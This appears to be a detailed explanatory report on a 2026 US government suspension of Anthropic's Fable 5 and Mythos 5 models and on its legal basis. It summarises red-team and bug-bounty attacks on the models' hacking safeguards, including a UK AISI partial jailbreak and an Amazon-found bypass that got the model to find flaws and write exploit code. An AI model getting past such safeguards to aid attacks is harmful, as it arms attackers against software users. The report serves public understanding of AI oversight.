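Anthropic gave two figures for the time spent attacking Fable 5's safeguards. Its launch announcement mentioned over 1,000 hours of a bug bounty, a contest that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Its June 12 statement gave a total of "thousands of hours" for all testers, without a breakdown. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* conflated the two, reporting that internal and external teams had tested Fable 5 for 1,000 hours.

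The bounty hunters spent those hours attacking Opus 4.8, fitted with similar filters, as a stand-in for Fable 5. A smaller private contest targeted Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Target | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bug bounty | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two narrow jailbreaks, none universal |
| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreaks |
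| Trajectory Labs, a private firm | Opus 4.8 with similar filters | At least 10 days | One method that worked on a Firefox attack, others on simpler tasks, none universal |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per attempt | Completed 5 percent of hacking tasks, compared with 57 percent on Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| UK AISI | Fable 5's final safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak that worked for single answers and sometimes for several steps of an attack |

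These are good results for Anthropic, with some limits. Unlike real attackers, contestants in the bounty could not fully automate their attacks or return to an earlier point in a conversation after the filters blocked it.

The British result was the most worrying. UK AISI's testers needed only a few hours to get answers to individual questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. Two days later they could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not reliably make it finish a long one, but they were working on changes that might succeed. UK AISI cautioned that the time its testers took did not measure the strength of the safeguards, because they had to adapt their methods to a new kind of test. It was still testing when Anthropic released the model.

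Anthropic disclosed at launch that UK AISI had "made progress" towards a universal jailbreak. Three days later, in its protest against the order, it wrote that no tester had found one and did not mention the progress. Both statements are accurate, but the second alone makes the safeguards seem stronger than they were. The British findings, public from June 9, gave officials more evidence that the safeguards might fail badly than anything Amazon is known to have reported. Yet the published accounts of the suspension attribute it to Amazon's report and do not mention UK AISI's findings.

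### Had the government approved the launch?

Anthropic's side made two different claims about whether the government had approved the release. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government of the planned release several times and the government did not object, according to *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*. By June 15, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), the company's position was that it had received "explicit approval from the government to deploy Fable".

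The weaker claim has more support. Neither article names an official who gave approval or cites a document. Anthropic did not claim approval in its statement on the night of the shutdown, though that would have been its best argument, and the June 2 order had not created a procedure for granting approval. But someone in the government may well have told Anthropic to go ahead, and the company may have taken that as the government's answer.

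If so, that person did not speak for the NSA. According to Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026), which cites *Washington Post* reporting, the agency was pushing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The agency with the most expertise in hacking therefore seems to have objected inside the government while Anthropic heard no objection. On the available evidence, the government had not cleared the model before the June order, but had only raised no objection with Anthropic.

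### From Amazon's call to the shutdown

Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and sells access to its models. After Amazon's researchers found the flaw, the company promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another matter. They encouraged him to take it to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. Herrera and Nolan's sources at Amazon said Jassy also told Bessent he was concerned about the hacking abilities of every leading model, including other companies' models.

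This makes the report sound almost accidental, but another source told Politico that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Axios reported that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning.

A White House official told Politico that they had run the finding past the NSA and felt they had "proof" (*The whirlwind 24 hours that led to export controls on Anthropic*). A US official later said the government had also run its own tests, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). The government has not published the results of either check.

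On Friday, officials spent hours trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. Anthropic's side says that the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern and gave the company 90 minutes to take down both versions, citing a "national security threat" without giving details. The deadline passed without a shutdown. Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, then phoned Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to say that a letter imposing export controls was coming. It arrived at 5:21 p.m.

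Amodei called back that night after realizing that the order effectively forced Anthropic to take the models offline. Lutnick answered that this was the goal, according to the US official who spoke to Axios. If that is right, the rule about foreign nationals was meant to shut the models down for Americans too. Users lost access at about 10 p.m.

The administration gave two different conditions for ending the halt. On June 12 an official said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, according to Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026). The next day David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, said the administration wanted Anthropic to fix the flaw so that Fable 5 could return. Anthropic could act only on the second condition. The fix turned out to be what mattered,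 and officials have not reported that they finished strengthening their systems before the models came back.

### How serious was the flaw?

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities despite its filters and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them.

Anthropic argued that this gave attackers almost nothing new. When it tested other models on the same material, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit code. If these results are right, this particular finding added almost no risk.

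Anthropic ran those tests itself, but an outside expert who read the research reached a similar view. Katie Moussouris runs Luta Security, a company that helps organisations handle reports of software flaws, and sits on a technical advisory committee of the Commerce Department. Anthropic sent her the research, and she told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026). In Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she wrote that the flaws in the test code were either already public or deliberately planted. She thought Fable 5 had done what defenders need a model to do, and called the order misguided.

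Administration officials described a much more serious problem, telling Fox Business that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model. Neither Moussouris's description nor Anthropic's supports that claim.

The Amazon research, as Moussouris described it, showed that a filter had failed. Since weak models can find the same flaws, it could not show whether the bypass would also have given access to Mythos-level skill on a harder task. Testing that would require using the same bypass on work that Opus 4.8 usually fails, such as the Firefox attacks. If the NSA did this and succeeded, officials had a strong case, but if it only confirmed that the bypass worked, they had learned only that one filter could be bypassed, which Anthropic did not deny.

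Many other security specialists sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, organized an open letter, "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections", which he and his co-signatories addressed on June 14 to Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as SC Media reported. Nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by June 16, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). They asked the government to lift the controls and argued that:

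- the bypass only allowed Fable 5 to review code for security, which is not an offensive ability;
- GPT-5.5, Anthropic's older models and Kimi could do the same;
- Fable 5's filters were already so strict that security workers joked about them on launch day;
- Mythos-class models are "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

The last claim is doubtful. By Anthropic's measurements, Mythos 5 is well ahead of other models at building attacks. On ExploitBench, which tests whether models can turn known flaws in Chrome's code engine into working attacks, it reached 78 percent of the available milestones, compared with 40 percent for Opus 4.8 and 34 percent for GPT-5.5. Stamos himself said in Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) that only Mythos 5 and its predecessor could turn such findings into fully autonomous attacks. Moussouris noted that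 her fellow signatories had not read the research. Their letter is good evidence that the reported behavior was ordinary, but much weaker evidence that a jailbroken Fable 5 would be harmless.

### What each side says about the refusal

| | Administration officials | Anthropic and people close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Fix the flaw or withdraw the model | Take both versions down within 90 minutes |
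| Anthropic's response | Amodei refused, and the company brushed off the problem | The company disputed how serious the flaw was but never refused to fix anything |
| Reaching Amodei | Anthropic said he was at a wellness retreat | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes |
| The partner list | Anthropic gave Mythos to a foreign company with Chinese ties | It worked with the government on access and cut the company off when asked |

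Sacks, giving the government's version, said that officials had asked Amodei to "fix the jail-break or de-deploy the model", as quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access*. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and imposed the controls only when that failed. IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, repeated the remark.

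The two accounts can mostly be reconciled. Anthropic later needed about two weeks to produce a fix that the government accepted, so nobody could have expected a proper one in 90 minutes. In practice, "fix or withdraw" meant withdraw, and Anthropic declined to do that until the letter came. Its representatives can therefore truthfully say that it never refused a fix, even though officials are right that it refused what they asked for.

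Anthropic's tone probably did not help. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company's first position was that "this is not a real issue". Its public statement that night made much the same point. Anthropic had already chosen to launch with filters that blocked many harmless requests, so it could perhaps have offered to make them stricter for a few days while it investigated. None of the accounts mentions Anthropic offering this or the government requesting it.

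### The partner list

Trust had already broken down over Project Glasswing. Weeks before the launch, Anthropic gave the government a list of 111 organisations that would get access to Mythos, and the administration approved it. Anthropic later told officials that about 50 more had been added, Herrera and Nolan reported, again relying on the *Post*. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of ties to China. Wired identified it as SK Telecom, according to Tom's Hardware's *SK Telecom named as the Korean carrier*. SK has said there is no basis for linking it to China.

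Anthropic revoked the company's access. The White House says it had threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic told Axios that no threat was needed. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* concluded that Amazon's findings were the last straw, but reminded readers that Jeff Bezos, Amazon's executive chairman, owns the *Post*.

Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites one unnamed source who said the White House acted partly because it suspected that a China-linked group had accessed Mythos. The claim may be a garbled version of the SK Telecom dispute. Anthropic said officials had not raised Chinese access with it.

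The partner list helps explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Its users already had the model without hacking filters, so a method of bypassing those filters gave them nothing new. Cutting them off makes more sense if officials doubted that Anthropic had chosen them carefully. Such doubts would also fit with the department's decision to restore Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations before it let Fable 5 return.

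### Was the Pentagon dispute a motive?

Earlier in 2026, the Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose". Anthropic wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When talks failed, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the label in court. When another part of the same administration stopped Anthropic's best product a few months later, many people suspected a connection.

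Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat who supports stricter oversight of AI, told CyberScoop that the administration's open hostility to Anthropic raised "serious questions" about whether security concerns were driving the decision. Nolan reported that Dean Ball, who briefly advised the Trump administration on AI, could not tell whether the decision was aimed at Anthropic or came from extreme caution about national security. Sacks and a White House official denied that the decision was linked to the Pentagon dispute.

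The suspicion has some support. The order named only Anthropic and left out competing products such as OpenAI's Daybreak, which CyberScoop described as offering similar vulnerability discovery. Officials' comments to Axios also showed personal dislike. They said colleagues who had argued for giving Anthropic another chance now felt betrayed, and they regarded a cybersecurity expert the company had enlisted as a "radical Democrat".

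However, an official told Axios that no other model posed a comparable threat because none had reached Mythos's level, and the ExploitBench scores support this for the unfiltered model. The White House had also been repairing relations with Anthropic after the Pentagon dispute, with Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, working to re-engage the company. Deliberate retaliation is therefore possible but unproven. It seems more likely that months of quarrelling left officials unwilling to believe Anthropic when it said the finding was minor.

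### How the models came back

Talks began the next day, Saturday, when Lutnick and Cairncross spoke with Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown and policy chief Sarah Heck, according to Quartz (2026). By Sunday, Anthropic's senior technical staff were in Washington. By Tuesday, June 16, the talks had ended without an agreement.

The US official who spoke to Axios said Anthropic wanted to prove it had already resolved the problem and was only fine-tuning its changes. CAISI and the NSA told the company the changes were not good enough, and it made more. Agency heads then approved the changes one by one. CAISI's tests had apparently counted for little in the decision to suspend the model, but its judgment helped decide when the model could return.

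Mythos 5 came back first, on June 26, for selected users. In his letter that day, Lutnick wrote that the joint work on both models had "yielded significant progress", as quoted in Axios' *Powerful Anthropic model, Fable 5, on track to return soon*. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards than Fable 5, but it returned sooner because the government could check a short list of organisations one at a time, whereas anyone could sign up for Fable 5. The controls ended on June 30 and Fable 5 returned the next day, while Mythos 5's partners abroad were still waiting.

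The main technical change was a new filter aimed at the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the filter blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases, and that anything that gets through is not detailed enough to help an attacker. The filter also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, which partly confirms Moussouris's prediction that any attempt to remove the behavior would make the model worse for defenders. After the model returned, she still complained about "trigger-happy guardrails" that block defenders.

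Anthropic also reported that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If CAISI thought so highly of the original safeguards, the case for an emergency shutdown looks weaker, but it is also odd that CAISI turned down Anthropic's first repairs. It may have thought that the safeguards were strong overall and that this one hole still needed closing. Both descriptions of CAISI's view are second-hand, from Anthropic and from an unnamed official.

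On June 30 Anthropic made four commitments to the US government:

1. It will give designated agencies expanded early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and lend staff to help with testing before broad release.
2. It will quickly investigate significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notify the government, and share new safeguards for independent testing.
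3. It will set up teams for joint research and provide computing power for government tests.
4. It will work with the government and other companies on a shared, voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Anthropic acknowledged that these commitments partly reflect existing work. The second is the most relevant to June, when Amazon had told Anthropic about the flaw but the government heard about it from Amazon's chief executive. The commitment might not have helped then, because it covers "significant" jailbreaks and Anthropic considered this one minor. To reduce disagreements about severity, the company began drafting a common scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. It also opened a reporting program for outside researchers and started setting up a team to watch for reports around the clock.

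None of the four commitments requires Anthropic to wait for the government's approval or to withdraw a model when asked. If officials made another 90-minute demand, the two sides could have the same argument again.

### What the halt cost

When access ended on June 12, developers found that their automated jobs had stopped partway through, and companies rushed to replace Fable 5 with competing models, including cheaper Chinese ones, Axios reported. The order was justified on national security grounds, yet some American businesses responded by relying more on Chinese technology.

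People who defend computer systems lost less than the protests suggested, because Fable 5's filters already sent most security work to Opus 4.8, which stayed online. Security workers who depended on Fable 5 for ordinary programming lost a better tool, but probably few lost much hacking ability. The loss of Mythos 5 was more serious, because Glasswing partners were using it to find flaws before attackers did. Approved American partners went without it for two weeks, and foreign partners for longer. Stamos was more worried that the government had set a precedent that American models "can't do defensive security research", as he told Axios.

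The suspension showed allied governments the risk of depending on American AI. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, pointed out that hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5, Nolan reported. Britain had particular reason to be annoyed, because its own institute had helped test the safeguards and its citizens then lost the model without warning. The suspension also hurt the program to promote American AI abroad, a priority for the administration. Ball said the sudden removal showed that the strategy behind the program was "no longer relevant" to decision makers, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026).

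The suspension's most lasting effect may be on cooperation with the government. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that AI companies might become less open with the government about their models. Anthropic had notified officials of its launch, let government teams attack its safeguards and published the British institute's partial success. Its model was suspended anyway, so a competitor might decide to disclose less. Companies that find flaws in other companies' models may also start telling only the developer. Amazon reported a weakness to both Anthropic and the government, and its own employees joked that it had "snitched". The resulting shutdown hurt Anthropic, in which Amazon had invested billions.

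### What it gained

The clearest gain is the new filter, which closed a hole that Anthropic had called minor and might otherwise have left open longer. The government also obtained written commitments on access and reporting, and its agencies gained some practice in evaluating a safeguard together. A person familiar with the matter told Axios that the order amounted to licensing in practice and that "companies will not screw with the White House". Some of the officials involved presumably see that as a gain too.

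The direct security benefit looks small. For 18 days, attackers could not use Fable 5 to find flaws, but they could find the same flaws with Kimi K2.7 or GPT-5.5. No public evidence shows that the shutdown stopped an attack. Anthropic was also keeping 30 days of customer traffic for both suspended models to study and block jailbreaks, so it could look for anyone who had used the jailbreak without shutting the models down.

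Officials can fairly answer that they did not know all this on June 12. They had a warning from a company that stood to lose money by giving it, calls from at least five others, and some form of confirmation from the NSA. The government can lift a halt at any time, but nobody can take back useful answers a model has already given an attacker. On those grounds, a weekend shutdown would have been defensible, even if the finding later turned out to be minor.

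The other two weeks are harder to defend. Anyone with access to the research could run the same material through older models in a few days, and Anthropic said on June 12 that it had already done so with GPT-5.5. By June 15, Moussouris had read the research and published her assessment. Unless the NSA had found something much worse than Amazon did, officials had enough information by then to let Fable 5 return with stricter filters while Anthropic finished the repair.

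## What legal powers were used to stop reviewed work?

The Commerce Department never had to defend those two extra weeks in court. It had acted under export control law, which lets officials impose a license requirement by private letter and exempts them from most of the procedures other federal agencies must follow. The officials who stopped virus experiments relied on the government's right to decide what it pays for. That power is well settled but applies only to people who accept government funding. The export control power behind the June order could reach any AI company, but it is unsettled whether the order was lawful, because the one known lawsuit against it ended before a ruling.

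### Stopping research by stopping the money

A university accepts the conditions of a federal grant when it draws the money. If it breaks them, federal grant rules let the agency withhold payments, refuse to cover particular costs, suspend or terminate the award, or start proceedings to bar the university from future awards. NIH can also stop a project without alleging a violation, because it pays most long grants in yearly instalments and can decline to pay the next one, as it did in 2014.

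Ending a grant midway is harder, because the agency needs a reason that the rules recognize. NIH didn't have one when it terminated EcoHealth's grant "for convenience" in 2020. Government-wide rules now also let an agency end an award that no longer serves its priorities, if the award's terms allow it. A researcher who thinks the agency acted unlawfully can sue, but probably won't get the experiment restarted quickly. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let NIH keep withholding money from hundreds of other grants it had terminated, because it found that claims for the money probably belonged in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award damages but rarely orders an agency to act.

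The 2014 pause and the 2025 halt could not bind a company that pays for its own virus experiments, because it has accepted no federal funding conditions. The main law that does cover such work applies to particular organisms. Anyone in the United States who holds a pathogen on the federal list of "select agents" must register, and needs approval for certain experiments, such as making a listed agent resistant to a drug that doctors use against it. In 2021, CDC used this list to regulate combinations of the COVID-19 and SARS viruses. But a dangerous experiment can start from an organism that isn't on the list.

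### The two provisions behind the June order

Officials stopped Fable 5 by using their power over private business under the Export Administration Regulations, which control exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. An exporter usually checks a public list to see whether its product needs a license. The government can also impose a license requirement on one company, without changing the list, by sending it an "is informed" letter.

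Commerce has sent such letters fairly regularly to makers of chips and chip-making equipment, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). Those letters concerned specific buyers, mainly in China, and often came shortly before a broader public rule. The June letter covered every foreign national in the world. Lutnick gave no reason for it beyond the laws he cited, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times republished as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

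One of those laws, 15 C.F.R. 744.22, allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will go to a "military-intelligence end use" in China, Russia or a few other countries, or to their military intelligence services. The rule defines that use narrowly, as building, operating or maintaining listed military items in support of such a service, so a hacker who uses Fable 5 to find a flaw in a bank's software doesn't obviously fit.

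Mayer Brown thought the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for fearing foreign military intelligence, but knew of no precedent for using that fear to require licenses for foreigners from every country. The government's best answer is that Anthropic sold Fable 5 to anyone who signed up and could not tell a Russian intelligence officer from a Canadian lawyer. That might justify a broad rule until the company could check its users, but it does not explain why the rule covered Anthropic's own foreign staff or the vetted users of Mythos 5, whose identities the company knew. Applying for individual licenses was not realistic either, because officials review applications under this rule with a presumption of denial.

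Lutnick's other authority, 50 U.S.C. 4817, fits the form of the letter much better. It covers "emerging and foundational technologies" and expressly allows interim controls "such as by informing a person that a license is required for export". However, it limits these controls to technology identified through an interagency process, which must include a public comment period.

On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had followed that process (Rep. Liccardo's office, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Kessler testified in July that "is informed" letters need no sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments. That is a fair description of ordinary letters of this kind, but it doesn't settle the matter for one that relies on section 4817. The department could point out that it invited public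 comment in 2018 on a list of candidate technologies that included AI. It could also argue that interim controls would be useless if officials had to finish identifying a technology before imposing them. That is a sensible reason to have written the section differently, but the text ties interim controls to technology already identified.

### Is using a model an export?

Both provisions apply to exports, but the models' weights never left servers run by Anthropic or its hosts. The department therefore needed another basis for treating a foreign user's access as an export. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the letter covered both sending the model abroad and releasing it to a foreign person inside the United States.

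That second kind of transaction is a deemed export. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Export*, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Release* defines releasing technology as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or exchanging the technology in speech or writing.

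The rule clearly covers Anthropic's foreign engineers who work with the weights. Rozenshtein (2026) wrote in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that export law applies most clearly to the weights, but noted that a control on them would not cover ordinary customers and might deny access to researchers needed to fix the flaw.

The case for a release is much weaker for a Fable 5 customer, who never sees the model's weights, design or code. The Harvard Law Review essay compares this to cloud computing, which the bureau has treated as a service outside its rules. It also cites a 2016 rule in which the bureau explained that "potential access" to technology does not reveal it. The bureau's opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 support this view. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bureau concluded in 2009 that a company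 renting out computing power is not the exporter when its customer uses that power to create controlled technology and download it. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that its members thought existing law didn't cover it.

One of the government's three possible replies is that the bureau had already qualified its cloud opinions. In its *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the bureau warned that giving others access to advanced chips for training AI models may require a license. But that warning concerned controlled hardware and the risk of weapons or military-intelligence use in China and certain other countries, so it offers some support for controlling remote access but little for a worldwide ban on using a chatbot.

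The government could also argue that access amounts to handing over the model if a rival can copy much of its ability by collecting its answers, a process called distillation. The Harvard essay responds with an analogy to object code, the machine-readable form of a program. The deemed-export rule expressly excludes object code, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. The analogy works well for foreigners living in the United States. It is weaker for users abroad, because the exclusion appears only in the deemed-export rule and sending a controlled program overseas is an export in any form. Even so, an Anthropic customer in Paris receives only answers, not a program. Distillation also requires a very large number of answers, so limiting bulk use would address the risk more directly than banning every foreign user.

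The most promising reply is that the model's answers are themselves the export. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and Rozenshtein says this arguably includes an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon. When Fable 5 sends exploit code to a user in another country, something has crossed a border, so the argument about release no longer applies. But the June letter named the models and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make, and most answers have nothing to do with hacking. A control on dangerous answers would have required Anthropic to keep exploit code away from foreigners, which its filters were already supposed to do for everyone. Rozenshtein concludes that a ban on all access would have to be justified as prevention, on the ground that the filters were not good enough, which was the fact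 in dispute. The theory fits Mythos 5 better because that model had no such filters.

Some export lawyers thought the government's position was sound. Loveless (2026), in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, argued that export controls have always covered intangible technology, and that officials who fear a leak of dangerous capability are prudent to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a strong argument for having such a power, but it doesn't show that Congress granted it. Based on the published arguments, the order was probably lawful for the weights, but its legality was arguable for exploit code and doubtful for the models' other outputs.

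It is doubtful that letting someone use a model counts as an export, but if it does, a company that builds Fable 5 into an internal tool may be exporting whenever a foreign employee uses it. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advised clients to check every program that might pass a prompt to a restricted model, including automated agents.

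### Does the First Amendment protect access?

An order that stops people from asking an AI model questions and reading its answers also raises a free speech problem. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about limits on exporting encryption software, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. That precedent helps someone who wants to publish code more than a company that keeps its code secret and sells answers. Courts have not settled whether a model's answers are protected speech. Foreigners abroad generally can't claim First Amendment rights, so the better plaintiff would be an American who had lost access.

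The law behind most US economic sanctions bars the president from restricting trade in "informational materials" such as books and films. Section 4817, which Lutnick had cited, is the one export provision that includes this limit. It forbids the Secretary to control technology "described in section 1702(b)", the part of the sanctions law that contains the exemption. The Harvard essay, however, describes the export regulations as lacking this limit.

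The exemption has gaps, including one for certain security-related export controls, and sanctions officials have read it as covering only works that already exist. The government would presumably argue that a chatbot's answers fall outside it because they aren't written until someone asks, though that is hard to reconcile with the theory that the same unwritten answers were exports in June.

### Why there was so little procedure

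When a federal agency makes a rule, the Administrative Procedure Act usually requires it to publish a proposal and take comments, and lets courts strike down arbitrary decisions. Section 4821 of title 50 of the U.S. Code exempts export controls from most of that law, including its rules on public comment, formal hearings and judicial review. Congress exempted them because an exporter given months of notice could ship everything before a control took effect. The same section requires the president to notify two congressional committees before amending the export regulations. A private letter doesn't amend the regulations, so it doesn't trigger that requirement.

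A company can still argue in court that officials exceeded their statutory powers or violated the Constitution. It can't make the usual argument that they ignored the evidence or treated the company differently from its competitors without a reason, which would have been the natural complaint in June. In 2025 the Supreme Court compared claims that an agency exceeded its powers to a "Hail Mary pass", a desperate long throw in American football.

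Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers, lost access to Fable 5 on June 12. Its developers include Canadians working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reported that the company sued in Washington on June 23, asked the court to vacate the order, and planned to seek an injunction while the case went on. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), it argued that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws. It also raised the informational-materials argument.

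The government lifted the controls a week later. Spencer Fane, the firm of Legion's lawyers, says in *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that Legion dropped the suit once access returned. Shutzer, one of those lawyers, said the case was about whether an agency can shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". No court ruled on that question. Federal judges sometimes hear a dispute that has ended if disputes of its kind always end too fast to litigate, but Legion would also have had to show that it could reasonably expect the same treatment again.

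Anthropic negotiated over the order and never sued, according to HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026). Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* suggested a challenge could point out that the administration had acted before finishing the hacking benchmarks its own June 2 order called for. The firm also expected judges to give the government leeway on national security, and noted that Amodei had just publicly endorsed a government power to block dangerous models. Courts later split in Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon. A federal appeals court upheld the company's designation as a supply-chain risk by 2 to 1 in September, but a California court had found a parallel designation to be unconstitutional retaliation, according to HSF Kramer's "Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld" (November 2026).

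The legal theory behind the June order therefore still stands. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he cited only a fresh evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. He conceded nothing about his authority. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the president's voluntary review process, S&P Global reported. A power that has not been litigated can be more useful to officials than one a court has defined, because a company that wants its product back quickly has little reason to challenge it.

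### What European law allows

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives officials written powers to act against AI that has already passed its checks.

| | US June order | AI Act, Article 82 | AI Act, Article 93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts | Commerce Secretary, by private letter | A national market surveillance authority | The European Commission |
| What it covers | Items under the export rules; whether that includes access to a model is disputed | High-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring | General-purpose AI models |
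| Ground for acting | Unacceptable risk of military-intelligence use | The system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety, rights or another public interest | A breach of duties, or serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk |
| Chance to respond first | None required | Normally at least ten working days, except in urgent cases | The same |

Under Article 82, the authority can order a company to remove a risk by a deadline without showing that the company did anything wrong or that the original assessment was mistaken. The authority informs the Commission, which then decides whether the measure was justified. Approval under such a law means that a company has met the rules, but officials can still act on a danger the rules missed.

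It would not have covered Fable 5, which is a general-purpose model, but Article 93 would have. That article lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission may first hold a structured dialogue with the developer and make its promises binding. A developer that doesn't comply with a request risks a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The developer can challenge the Commission in the EU's courts.

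The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on August 2, 2026, too late for the events of June. Article 82 will matter little until the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying those duties until as late as December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Commission can order a model off the European market, but users elsewhere would keep access to it. The June order removed Fable 5 worldwide because the company that ran it was American.

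### What Britain can and cannot do

Britain has no general law that lets ministers order a developer to withdraw an AI model because it is too good at hacking. UK AISI cannot block a release. According to The Next Web, it lost access to both models in June, along with other foreign users, while it was still evaluating them.

Some older British laws could address parts of the problem. A 2021 act lets ministers block or unwind purchases of AI companies and their assets on national security grounds. Export law covers sending technology abroad electronically, and officials can require a license when they suspect a weapons-related or military use. But export controls help only when the exporter is in Britain, and most leading models come from American companies.

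The position is almost the reverse for pathogens. British rules on genetically modified organisms apply to every laboratory, whoever pays for the work. A laboratory needs consent from the Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, before it starts the riskiest classes of experiment. The regulator's inspectors can prohibit an activity that threatens serious injury, and the laboratory can appeal to a tribunal. A privately funded virus experiment that an American funding halt would not cover would face a binding review in Britain. But a model that the US government can shut off in an evening could stay on sale in Britain, where ministers could only ask for its withdrawal. eWeek reported that Britain was considering a legal duty to submit models for testing in 2026. Such a duty would secure the institute's access, but ministers would need a separate power to act on its findings.

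## How have later AI models been reviewed?

After the June order, American officials mostly got what they wanted from AI companies by asking. OpenAI delayed its next model at their request. Officials then wrote down a review process in August and signed a safety accord with six companies in September. On June 18, while Fable 5 was still offline, Axios' *AI+ Government* described the administration's approach as case-by-case interventions without clear rules. Reviews have since become somewhat more consistent for the few companies that officials consult. But the government has not published its rules, so customers, smaller developers and most of Congress can't tell what they are.

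### OpenAI's GPT-5.6

On June 24, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government wanted the company's next model to go first to a short list of trusted partners. He said officials would be "approving access customer by customer" during this preview. According to Stan's *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (2026), the request came out of talks with the national cyber director's office and the White House science office. Stan called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. The reported concern was hacking, as with Fable 5.

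OpenAI began the preview of GPT-5.6 on June 26, the same day the Commerce Department let selected users return to Mythos 5. GPT-5.6 came in three versions, and only the strongest, Sol, was more capable than OpenAI's earlier models, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. The company limited all three.

OpenAI's public announcement described a smaller government role than Altman had, saying only that the company had shared its partners' participation with the government. Sharing a list lets officials object, but under the customer-by-customer approval Altman described, no customer gets access until officials agree. Altman's account is probably closer to what happened, because he was speaking to the staff who would have to run the preview.

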